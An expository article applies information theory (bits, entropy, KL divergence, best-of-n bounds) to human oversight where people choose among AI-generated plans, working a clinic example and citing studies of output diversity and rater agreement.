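# How much human preference gets through when people choose among AI-generated plans

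## Choosing among AI-generated plans, and what a bit measures

Choosing among AI-generated plans is a form of human oversight in which an AI system drafts one or more written plans and a person picks, ranks, approves or rejects them before anyone carries them out. The system is the generator, the drafts that reach the person are the candidates, and the person is the evaluator. This lets one person direct far more work than she could plan herself, but she has to express what she wants from that work through a very small signal, often a single click. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to measure how much of her preference the signal conveys.

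Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposes a general version of this arrangement for AI safety. It divides the work into roles, as an alternative to the picture of advanced AI as a "unitary agent", a single system that holds its own goals, forms plans that nobody else may be able to read, and acts on them. In Drexler's model, a person supplies the goal as a prompt, perhaps with a budget limit or a rough sketch of a plan. Generators produce a diverse set of plans, and other systems, called critics, compare and evaluate them to help with the selection. Separate systems then carry out the selected plan in small steps, on a schedule and within a budget, while monitors check the interim results and prompt revisions. Most of the generated plans are discarded, which Drexler treats as routine rather than wasteful.

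Part of the scheme's appeal is that the plans must be written down. The systems that act on a plan must be able to interpret it, so a person can often read it too, and Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. One very capable model could draft plans, criticise them and act on them. He thinks the scheme suits long projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but is a poor fit for tasks where one person decides from moment to moment, such as driving. He also gives travel planning as a small everyday example.

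The original post is less clear about who makes the final choice. It assigns selection to "comparison and evaluation mechanisms", and commenters read this differently. One had assumed that humans would answer a query at each decision, while another thought a model of the users' preferences could do the evaluating. Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures*, states that "choice is a human function", with AI systems supplying evaluation and explanation. This relies heavily on human choice, and one commenter on the original post doubted that choosing could convey enough preference. The commenter argued that choosing from even an absurdly long list of candidates would extract only a few bytes of preference, while a plan for an advanced task contains kilobytes.

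### How people choose among drafts today

The clearest current examples of people choosing among AI-generated candidates are in coding tools. Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, has a command called best-of-n, named after the technique of generating n candidates and keeping the one judged best. The command gives the same task to several models at once, each working in an isolated copy of the code. Another agent comments on the results, and the user picks one or asks for the good parts to be merged. These candidates are finished code rather than plans, and Cursor's staff acknowledged after the release that the command did not work with the editor's planning mode. An earlier version was closer to Drexler's picture because, according to Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog*, users could plan with parallel agents and review several plans. Techzine's *Cursor 2.0 introduces parallel agents and new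 model* reported that up to eight agents could work in parallel. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, offers a similar choice. According to OpenAI's announcement, which a user reposted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, people can explore several solutions to one task and "pick the best approach".

Pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two candidates is better, is common in model training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows an early Anthropic interface in which a labeler talks with a model and must then choose between two answers. Thinking Machines' *Learning from Preferences* recommends pairwise comparison for tasks where a program can't run a simple test of correctness, and most plans can't be tested that way. Developers can use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new outputs in the evaluators' place. They usually convert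 comparisons to scores with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, as *Lecture 8* on the textbook's website explains. It gives each candidate a score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Two candidates with equal scores each win half the time, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring candidate a 73% chance of winning, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

Often there is only one plan, and the person approves or rejects it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode in which the model studies the code and writes a plan, and ordinarily doesn't edit the source files until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the user can approve the plan and let the work run under automatic checks, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning and explain what should change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite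 it, which lets her express her preferences in much more detail than a yes or no. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar approval step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of plans, but only 3% of the tool's requests for permission to take a single action.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Learning how a fair coin landed gives 1 bit. Settling a question with four equally likely answers takes 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough, one to narrow the four answers to two and one to choose between those two. In general, singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which you raise 2 to get N. Bits from independent questions add up. For example, two independent questions with four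 equally likely answers each have 4 × 4 = 16 joint answers, and log₂ 16 = 4 bits, 2 from each question.

Entropy extends this to outcomes that are not equally likely. It is the uncertainty of an outcome before anyone knows it, in bits. An outcome with probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits when it happens, so a rare outcome is worth more than a common one. Entropy is the average of these values, each weighted by its probability:

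H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Anthropic's two rejection rates make a convenient test. For someone who knows only that users reject 39% of plans, the entropy of the next verdict is 0.39 × 1.36 + 0.61 × 0.71 ≈ 0.96 bits, close to the full bit of a coin toss. For a permission request, with its 3% rejection rate, the entropy is 0.03 × 5.06 + 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.19 bits. The answer is nearly always yes, so hearing it teaches an observer very little on average. (Both figures pool many users and many tasks. A colleague who knew a particular user's habits might find her verdicts easier to predict.)

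Neither figure measures preference yet. For that one needs mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, on average. To find it, take the entropy of the thing one wants to know and subtract the entropy that is left after seeing the signal:

I(preference; choice) = H(preference) − H(preference, given the choice)

Suppose a traveller has one favourite among four destinations, two by the sea and two in the mountains, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be her favourite. Her preference then has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An assistant drafts a seaside trip and a mountain trip, and she picks the one with the same setting as her favourite. Two destinations are still possible, which leaves log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty, so her choice reveals 2 − 1 = 1 bit about where she wants to go.

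Now suppose she chooses between the two drafts by tossing a coin. Her choice is as hard to predict as before, so its entropy is still 1 bit. But all four destinations remain equally likely afterwards, so the choice has revealed 2 − 2 = 0 bits about her preference. A log of varied choices can therefore have high entropy and contain no information about what the person wants.

The choice may also carry information about something other than preference. If the traveller always takes whichever draft comes first on the screen, her choices depend only on the order of the drafts and reveal nothing about her taste in holidays. Real judgments usually mix preferences with other influences. *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness and honesty among the things that end up in a reward model's single score, along with format, length, the annotator's psychology and culture, and the interface the annotator used. So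 the entropy of someone's choices sets an upper limit on how much they can reveal about her preferences, but entropy alone doesn't guarantee that they reveal anything.

### Channel capacity and KL divergence

In information theory, a channel is anything that takes in one quantity and gives out a possibly garbled version of it. Channel capacity is the most mutual information a channel can carry per use. For example, a yes/no button might register the opposite of what the sender meant 11 times in 100, at random. The noise has an entropy of 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50 bits. If the sender means yes and no equally often, the receiver also sees them equally often, so the received signal has an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the noise leaves 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits of information per press. No other mix of yes and no gets more information through, so the button's capacity is 0.50 bits per press.

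Capacity describes the best case, and a channel in actual use can convey much less. Suppose the sender uses the same faulty button but means yes nine times in ten. The receiver now sees yes with probability 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.81, so the received signal has an entropy of about 0.70 bits. Subtracting the 0.50 bits of noise leaves only 0.20 bits per press. The button's error rate hasn't changed, but each press conveys less because the receiver could already guess most of the answers. An evaluator who sometimes misreads a plan is also a noisy channel, but nobody knows her error rate in advance.

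KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is useful here because choosing changes the mix of plans that survive. With q for an option's probability before the change and p for its probability after, the formula is

D = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

Suppose a generator drafts seaside and mountain trips in equal numbers, and three quarters of the trips travellers choose are seaside ones. The divergence is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.19 bits. If travellers chose only seaside trips, it would be 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and if the mix stayed the same, it would be 0. The divergence is not quite a distance, because swapping the two mixes in the formula gives about 0.21 bits instead of 0.19.

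The earlier caution about entropy also applies here. The calculation uses only the two mixes, so the shift is 0.19 bits whether travellers chose the seaside trips because they love the sea or because the website happened to list them first.

### A clinic manager and eight plans

Suppose the manager of a clinic wants a new appointment system and asks an AI to propose one. The AI writes 8 plans of about 600 words each. Every plan settles 25 decisions that matter to her, such as how far ahead patients can book, how many slots the clinic keeps free for people who fall ill that morning, and what happens when someone misses an appointment. Each decision has 4 viable options. A missed appointment, for instance, might lead to no action, a text message, a phone call or a fee.

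If the four options for each decision are equally likely to be the one she would want, and the decisions are independent, then each decision carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the whole plan carries 25 × 2 = 50 bits. The plan is then one of 4²⁵, or about 1.1 quadrillion, possible appointment systems. The 50-bit figure is generous, because most clinics probably want the same thing on some of these points, and a decision carries less than 2 bits when its answer is partly predictable.

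The 50 bits measure the 25 decisions in a plan, so two plans that make the same decisions in different words count as one. A computer would store the text of a 600-word plan in a few kilobytes, the unit that Drexler's commenter had in mind, but much of that is phrasing, which the manager may not care about at all.

Her instructions to the generator settle 6 of the 25 decisions, which account for 6 × 2 = 12 bits. The other 19 are open decisions, which matter to her but which her instructions do not settle. They hold 19 × 2 = 38 bits. About 275 billion different plans (4¹⁹) would follow her instructions exactly, and she will see eight of them.

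| Part of the plan | Decisions | Working | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by her instructions | 6 | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| Open | 19 | 19 × 2 | 38 |
| Whole plan | 25 | 25 × 2 | 50 |

Whichever plan she picks, all 25 decisions will have an answer, because the clinic will get one definite appointment system, but her preferences may not have produced those answers. She might pick the fifth plan for the way it handles same-day illness and never notice that it charges patients for missed appointments. The remainder is the part of the plan's content that her choice does not settle, and it must come from something else, either her own instructions or the generator's habits. How much of the 50 bits can her choice settle?

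## The most a single choice can carry

In the invented clinic example, the manager picks one of eight plans, so her choice can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 of the 50 bits. Real evaluators convey less because they sometimes misread plans or contradict themselves. The maximum depends only on the number of options, so it is 3 bits whether the plans run to 600 words or 60,000.

### Approving, picking and ranking

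If the manager sees one plan and approves or rejects it, she has two possible answers and conveys at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A pairwise comparison also conveys at most 1 bit. If she approves or rejects each of the eight plans separately, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of answers, so she can convey up to 8 bits.

A full ranking can carry more information than a single pick, because K plans have K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1). Eight plans have 8! = 40,320 orders, so ranking them can carry up to log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits. Treating the ranking as a series of picks gives the same total. Picking the best of eight carries up to 3 bits, picking the best of the remaining seven carries up to 2.81, and so on down to the last two, which gives 3 + 2.81 + 2.58 + 2.32 + 2 + 1.58 + 1 ≈ 15.3 bits.

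*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes human rankings of AI outputs with a model of this kind, Plackett–Luce, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two outputs. The paper also examines the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI split each ranking of K outputs into K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Eight plans would give 28 comparisons. Twenty-eight unrelated comparisons could carry 28 bits, but 28 from a single ranking can carry at most 15.3, because many of them follow from the others. If she ranks the first plan above the second and the second above the third, she has also ranked the first above the third. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, treating each ranking as one answer gives more precise estimates than splitting it into pairs.

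A choice carries the maximum information only if an observer considers every option equally likely beforehand. Suppose seven of the eight drafts have an obvious flaw, and a colleague who has read them is 90% sure which one the manager will pick. If the other seven share the remaining 10% equally, each has a probability of 1/70, and the entropy of her choice is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 6.13 ≈ 0.75 bits, a quarter of the 3-bit maximum. Her choice may still matter a great deal to the clinic.

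### How far picking moves the plan

The manager's pick also changes the plan the clinic gets, from the first one the generator wrote to the best of eight. KL divergence measures how different those two outcomes are.

To calculate it, imagine that she could put every plan the generator might write in order, from worst to best, with no ties. Each plan then has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the generator's output that she likes less. A single fresh draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n independent drafts falls below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives nuⁿ⁻¹, the factor by which picking multiplies the chance of ending up with a plan near rank u. With eight drafts, plans at the very top become 8 times as likely as before, and plans in the middle become only 8 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.06 times as likely. The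 KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the plans that win:

D = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The middle step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n over the winning plans. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.443 bits.

| Candidates (n) | log₂ n | 1.443 × (n − 1)/n | Shift in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
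| 8 | 3.00 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1.43 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 1.44 | 8.5 |

The shift is always smaller than log₂ n because of the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that putting two probability distributions through the same procedure can't increase the KL divergence between them. Suppose a second person chooses among the eight plans by rolling an eight-sided die, and both people record all eight plans and the one chosen. For any given set of plans, the die gives each one a 1/8 chance, while the manager is certain to pick her favourite. The KL divergence between the two kinds of record is therefore log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits. Deleting the seven losing plans from both leaves an ordinary draft from the generator in the die-roller's record and a best-of-eight plan in the manager's, so those two can differ by at most 3 bits.

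The deleted plans account for the whole gap between 3 bits and 1.74 bits. When the manager picks a plan of rank u, each deleted plan must rank below u, which gives ln(1/u) nats of information about it. This averages 1/8 of a nat per deleted plan, so the seven deleted plans together account for 7/8 of a nat, or 1.26 bits.

Someone who has read all eight plans and sees which one the manager picked can learn up to 3 bits about her preference. The 1.74 bits measure how far her pick moves the clinic's plan from what the generator would have supplied without her. That is also the most, on average, that someone who reads only the winning plan, such as a nurse who works from it, can learn about her preference. A full ranking doesn't move the plan any further, because the clinic still gets the plan at the top. The other 12.3 bits have no effect unless someone uses them to write new plans or train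 a reward model.

Researchers often treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. Choosing from more drafts makes the better output nearly certain, but the divergence can never exceed 1 bit, while the formula keeps growing with n. With eight drafts, the worse output is chosen only if all eight are the worse one, which has a probability of 1/256. The entropy of the result is then about 0.04 bits, so the true divergence is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 bits, while the formula gives 1.74 bits.

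The formula is nearly exact when repeats are rare. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. In the invented clinic, if all 275 billion plans that follow the manager's instructions were equally likely, the error for eight drafts would be at most 2 × 8 × 7 ÷ 275 billion, or less than a billionth of a nat. But the formula can be far off when one answer is much more likely than the others. In a test with Google's Gemma 2 model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was a poor estimate once the number of drafts reached about 20.

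*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound from the data processing inequality and gives conditions under which it is exact. There must be infinitely many possible outputs, no two with the same score, and the scores must vary continuously. With a finite number of outputs, a single plan covers a range of ranks on the 0-to-1 scale. Converting ranks into plans merges that range, which can only bring the two distributions closer.

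A shift of 1.74 bits can still mean a much better plan. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n drafts beats a fresh draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and nearly that often when ties are rare. For the best of eight, the limit is 8/9, or about 89%.

### Buying more bits

Adding candidates raises the limit very slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many plans. A choice that carries 20 bits needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates, or about 630 million words for the manager to read. Moving the plan itself by 20 bits takes about 2.85 million candidates (2²¹·⁴⁴), because the losing plans account for about 1.44 bits of the choice.

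Sending drafts back until a good one arrives has the same problem. If a share w of the generator's drafts would satisfy the manager, she reads an average of 1/w drafts to find one she approves, and Beirami and colleagues show that the approved plan has shifted by log₂(1/w) bits. If she would accept one draft in 8, she reads 8 on average for a shift of 3 bits, and if she would accept only one in 16, she reads 16 on average for 4 bits.

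Working in rounds avoids the doubling. Suppose the manager picks one of eight plans, the generator writes eight variations on it, and she picks again. As long as each round offers her a new choice, seven rounds can carry 7 × 3 = 21 bits, and she reads only 7 × 8 = 56 plans. To convey 21 bits in a single pick, she would have to read about 2.1 million.

The shift in the plan adds up in a similar way. Beirami and colleagues prove this for a model that drafts n versions of each block and keeps the best before writing the next. The total shift is at most the single-pick formula multiplied by the number of blocks. The same reasoning applies to rounds of variation, so seven rounds of picking one plan from eight can shift the plan by at most 7 × 1.74 ≈ 12.2 bits, compared with a plan that went through seven rounds of random variation.

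The rounds have to build on each other. If the generator wrote eight unrelated plans every time and the manager kept her favourite so far, she would end up with the best of 56, and identifying that plan takes only log₂ 56 ≈ 5.8 bits. At the other extreme, each round could vary a single decision. Her choice among four plans that differ only in what happens after a missed appointment would settle 2 bits. Nineteen such rounds would settle all 38 open bits with 19 × 4 = 76 plans. But the manager would then be filling in a questionnaire, and someone would have to know which 19 decisions to ask her about.

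Rounds also add less when the variations are too similar. *EvoFlux* (2026) tested a system that improves tool-using workflows for small language models by repeatedly varying earlier ones. With 18 candidates per task, its best workflows scored an average of 3.94 with Qwen3.5-4B, against 3.91 for the best of 18 random candidates from the same pool. With Llama-3.2-3B and 14 candidates, the scores were 2.45 and 2.39. The paper attributes the small gap to each variation resembling its parent, which means a random selection already captures much of the variety. The test can't show how rounds compare with writing 18 fresh workflows, because the random candidates also came from EvoFlux.

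### Near-duplicate plans

Eight plans give the manager eight options only if they all differ in substance. Suppose four of the drafts in the invented clinic describe essentially the same appointment system, two describe another, and the last two each describe a system of their own. She then has four options, and her pick can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Her choice among the four near-duplicates adds no useful information.

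The effective number of distinct plans also accounts for how unevenly the generator's drafts are divided among the kinds of plan. It is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of that distribution. Here H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, so the effective number is 2¹·⁷⁵ ≈ 3.4. A generator that always drafts in these proportions offers about as much variety as one that writes 3.4 kinds of plan equally often. If the manager is as likely to favour each kind as the generator is to write it, her pick carries at most 1.75 bits, however many drafts she sees.

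(A similar-sounding measure has a different use. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculate an "effective number of samples", n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem. It can never exceed 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1 even a thousand attempts are worth only about ten. But this describes how precisely the attempts measure a model's accuracy, and Bay and Yearick treat choosing among them as a separate problem.)

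Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that ten answers from a leading model often amount to only two to four different ones. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) had 20 models answer each of 1,100 prompts ten times. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers on average, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.04. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.74 but scored below GPT-4o on a measure that also took quality into account.

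Newer models show a similar pattern. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that ten answers from GPT-6-Sol fell into 3.67 groups on average, with an entropy of 1.46 bits, equivalent to 2¹·⁴⁶ ≈ 2.8 equally common answers. This may overstate the usual variety, because the study kept only prompts that had drawn varied answers in a preliminary test. When the model used any of five systems for remembering the user's past conversations, the entropy fell to between 0.67 and 1.02 bits, or about 1.6 to 2.0 equally common answers. The new questions concerned different situations from those in which users had stated their preferences, so the model was not simply giving people what they had asked for. A manager whose assistant draws on her past conversations may therefore have fewer real options among her eight drafts.

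Some of this sameness comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from different stages of its training. Among 16 outputs per prompt, the effective number of dissimilar ones fell from about 3.4 before post-training to about 1.8 at the end. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those would matter little to an evaluator.

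Drafts from several models, like those Cursor's best-of-n command produces, may also overlap. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts and scored how similar they were in meaning. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Within a single model, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

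Those scores are hard to interpret, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of responses to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs score above 0.8. When they instead sorted metaphors from 15 models by idea, they still found an effective number of only 3.34 ideas per topic. About 80% of the responses about time compared it to a river, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons.

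Rewording the request may not add much variety. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), the gains from best-of-n disappear when the prompts are near-rephrasings of one another, and are largest when each prompt suggests a different idea relevant to the task.

Most of these studies used outputs much shorter than a 600-word plan, and longer outputs can differ in more ways. Eight clinic plans might rarely be complete duplicates but could still agree on many individual decisions. If all eight include a fee for missed appointments, the manager can't object to the fee by picking a different plan.

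## Correcting for evaluators' errors and disagreements

In the invented clinic example, the manager's pick of one plan in eight carries the full 3 bits only if she always recognises the plan she would like best. The corrections for errors depend on her accuracy, meaning how often her answer matches the one she would give if she fully understood the plans. (Even that answer could turn out badly for the clinic, but that is a separate problem.)

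### Correcting a choice for errors

When an evaluator with accuracy p compares two candidates, and each is equally likely to be the better one, her answer carries

I = 1 − H(p)

bits, where H(p) is the entropy of whether her answer is right. At 75% accuracy, H = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81, which leaves 0.19 bits. The faulty yes/no button with its 11% error rate followed the same formula.

| Accuracy | H(p) | Bits per comparison | Comparisons per bit |
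|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 34 |
| 52% | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 870 |

As an evaluator's accuracy falls towards 50%, the information in her comparisons falls much faster. Each comparison conveys 0.53 bits if she is right 90% of the time, but only about a third as much if she is right 75% of the time. The amount of information depends on how far her accuracy is from 50%, in either direction. Someone who was wrong 90% of the time would also convey 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew this could reverse her answers.

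For a choice among N candidates, the formula is

I = log₂ N − H(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(N − 1)

This formula assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be her favourite and that, when she errs, she is equally likely to pick any of the others. H(p) is the uncertainty about whether she found her favourite, and the last term is the uncertainty about which of the other N − 1 it was if she didn't. If the clinic manager finds the best of eight plans half the time, her choice carries 3 − 1 − 0.5 × 2.81 ≈ 0.6 bits, about four fifths less than the 3 bits it would carry if she always found the best.

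At a given accuracy, the evaluator's choice carries the least information when her errors are spread evenly over the wrong plans. Suppose instead that the eight plans form four similar pairs, and that she always finds the right pair but then guesses between its two members. She is still right half the time, but her choice narrows eight possibilities to two, so it carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The 0.6 bits for evenly spread errors is therefore the minimum at her accuracy, as long as whoever interprets her choice knows what kind of errors she makes.

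Errors also reduce how far her pick moves the clinic's plan. A perfect pick from eight independent drafts shifts it by 1.74 bits. If she picks the best draft half the time and otherwise one of the other seven at random, the chance of ending up with a plan near rank u changes by a factor of

½ × 8u⁷ + ½ × (8/7)(1 − u⁷) = 4/7 + (24/7)u⁷

Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the plans she picks gives about 0.32 bits. The very best plans become 4 times as likely as before, instead of 8 times. The worst plans are still 0.57 times as likely as before, though she would almost never choose them if she picked perfectly.

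### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Researchers can't look up what an evaluator would have chosen with full understanding. They can measure rater agreement, which is how often two evaluators give the same answer to the same comparison. Two raters with accuracy p agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for accuracy p in terms of the agreement rate a gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If two raters agree 73% of the time, √(2a − 1) = √0.46 ≈ 0.68, so each is right about 84% of the time and each comparison carries 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 bits. Agreement of 73% carries less information than it seems to because two people tossing coins would agree half the time.

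The closest published case to choosing between long plans is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Experts compared pieces of work that take a professional about seven hours to produce. They spent more than an hour on the average comparison but agreed with each other only 70.8% of the time. Under the formula, this corresponds to 82% accuracy and 0.33 bits. That conversion is rough because the experts could also declare a tie, and a tie against a preference counted as half an agreement. Two experts who chose at random among win, loss and tie would therefore score 56% agreement, compared with 50% if ties weren't allowed.

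The way ties are counted can greatly change how much evaluators appear to agree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one person saw a tie and the other had a preference. If none of the matching answers were ties, the two people agreed in 81% of the comparisons where both took a side (44 of every 54). If some were ties, the figure is lower.

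Agreement also varies with the material. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. When the dataset was new, Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time.

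Some datasets report much higher reliability because they discard disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. But the researchers collected three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. Even if five people answered a yes/no question by tossing coins, at least three would always match. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two similar datasets without this filtering. Filtering may produce cleaner training data, but agreement measured after filtering can't show how accurate a single evaluator is.

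### Asking the same person twice

Two people may disagree because they want different things. Having one person judge the same pair twice avoids this problem, so repeat judgments are a better guide to how reliably an evaluator expresses her own preference.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If the errors in the two sessions were independent, this implies 80% accuracy and 0.28 bits per comparison. People chose the same response again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences,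 so closer pairs might have produced less consistent answers.

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Implied bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP*, between annotators | nearly 80% | 89% | 0.49 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, between experts | 71% | 82% | 0.33 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person after three days | 68% | 80% | 0.28 |
| Wu, new raters against 2022 labels | 56% | 67% | 0.09 |

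Fewer studies have looked at longer gaps between ratings. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.54 for one annotator who rated the same images again after six months. Most of the changes were between neighbouring scores.

Evaluators seem more consistent within a single round of judgments, but that consistency is easier to achieve. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), 83% to 89% of each evaluator's choices matched the ranking implied by those choices. Each evaluator judged 170 pairs drawn from 130 texts, so a typical text appeared fewer than three times, and a ranking built from so few comparisons will fit most of them even if the evaluator is inconsistent. The consistency was clearly better than chance in 34 of the 45 conditions.

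Sometimes there may be no preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-identical items that the same annotator had scored more than once in the PRISM dataset. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly identical items and judged that 57% were non-attitudes, answers from people who had no real opinion but had to enter something. They attributed another 32% to preferences constructed on the spot from whatever seemed relevant.

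Accuracy means something different in these two cases. If the clinic manager doesn't care how appointment reminders are worded, she can't choose the wrong wording, and the wording isn't an open decision. If she forms her view of missed-appointment fees as she reads, her answer may depend on whether the plan calls the fee a penalty or a deposit.

A fluent justification for a choice is weak evidence of a stable preference. In 200 of Wu's trials, the page that asked participants to justify their choice showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch only 9% of the time, and some praised specific details of the response they had rejected. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since the page showed only one response, the texts were unfamiliar, and some explanations still described the response the participant had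 actually chosen.

Errors can also be hard to detect after training. If evaluators are 80% accurate and 10% of their answers are then reversed at random, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the information from each comparison falls from 0.28 to 0.17 bits. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train reward models, the models' accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss.

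### Shared bias and differences in values

The agreement formula overestimates accuracy when evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose two evaluators both pick the longer plan in 40% of comparisons, and the longer plan is better only half the time. In the other 60% they judge independently, with 84% accuracy and 73% agreement. Overall they agree in 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.73 ≈ 84% of comparisons, from which the formula gives 91% accuracy and 0.57 bits. Their real accuracy is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.84 ≈ 70%, which gives only 0.12 bits.

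Repeated ratings can agree and still be wrong, because a person can make the same mistake twice. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) asked people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assess 50 research papers in two separate rounds. The model's answers were more reproducible than the people's, but the paper warns that a model can repeat the same systematic bias. Agreement also doesn't show that raters are right more often than wrong. On a two-way choice, two raters who err independently agree 73% of the time whether both are 84% accurate or both are 16% accurate.

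Errors may also lean in one direction, and averaging over more people would not remove such errors. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the consistent annotators may not have been right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves the models trained on the data.

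Raters may also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose half of a clinic's staff want more same-day slots, the other half want longer appointments, and everyone votes for the plan they prefer. Two randomly chosen people agree 50% of the time, so the formula gives 0 bits, even though each vote carries a full bit of information about what the person who cast it prefers.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise when it comes from carelessness or unclear guidelines, and as signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Much of the disagreement seems to be signal. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators preferred opposite responses in more than 30% of examples, even when slight preferences were not counted. More than 75% of those disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Factual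 or other errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

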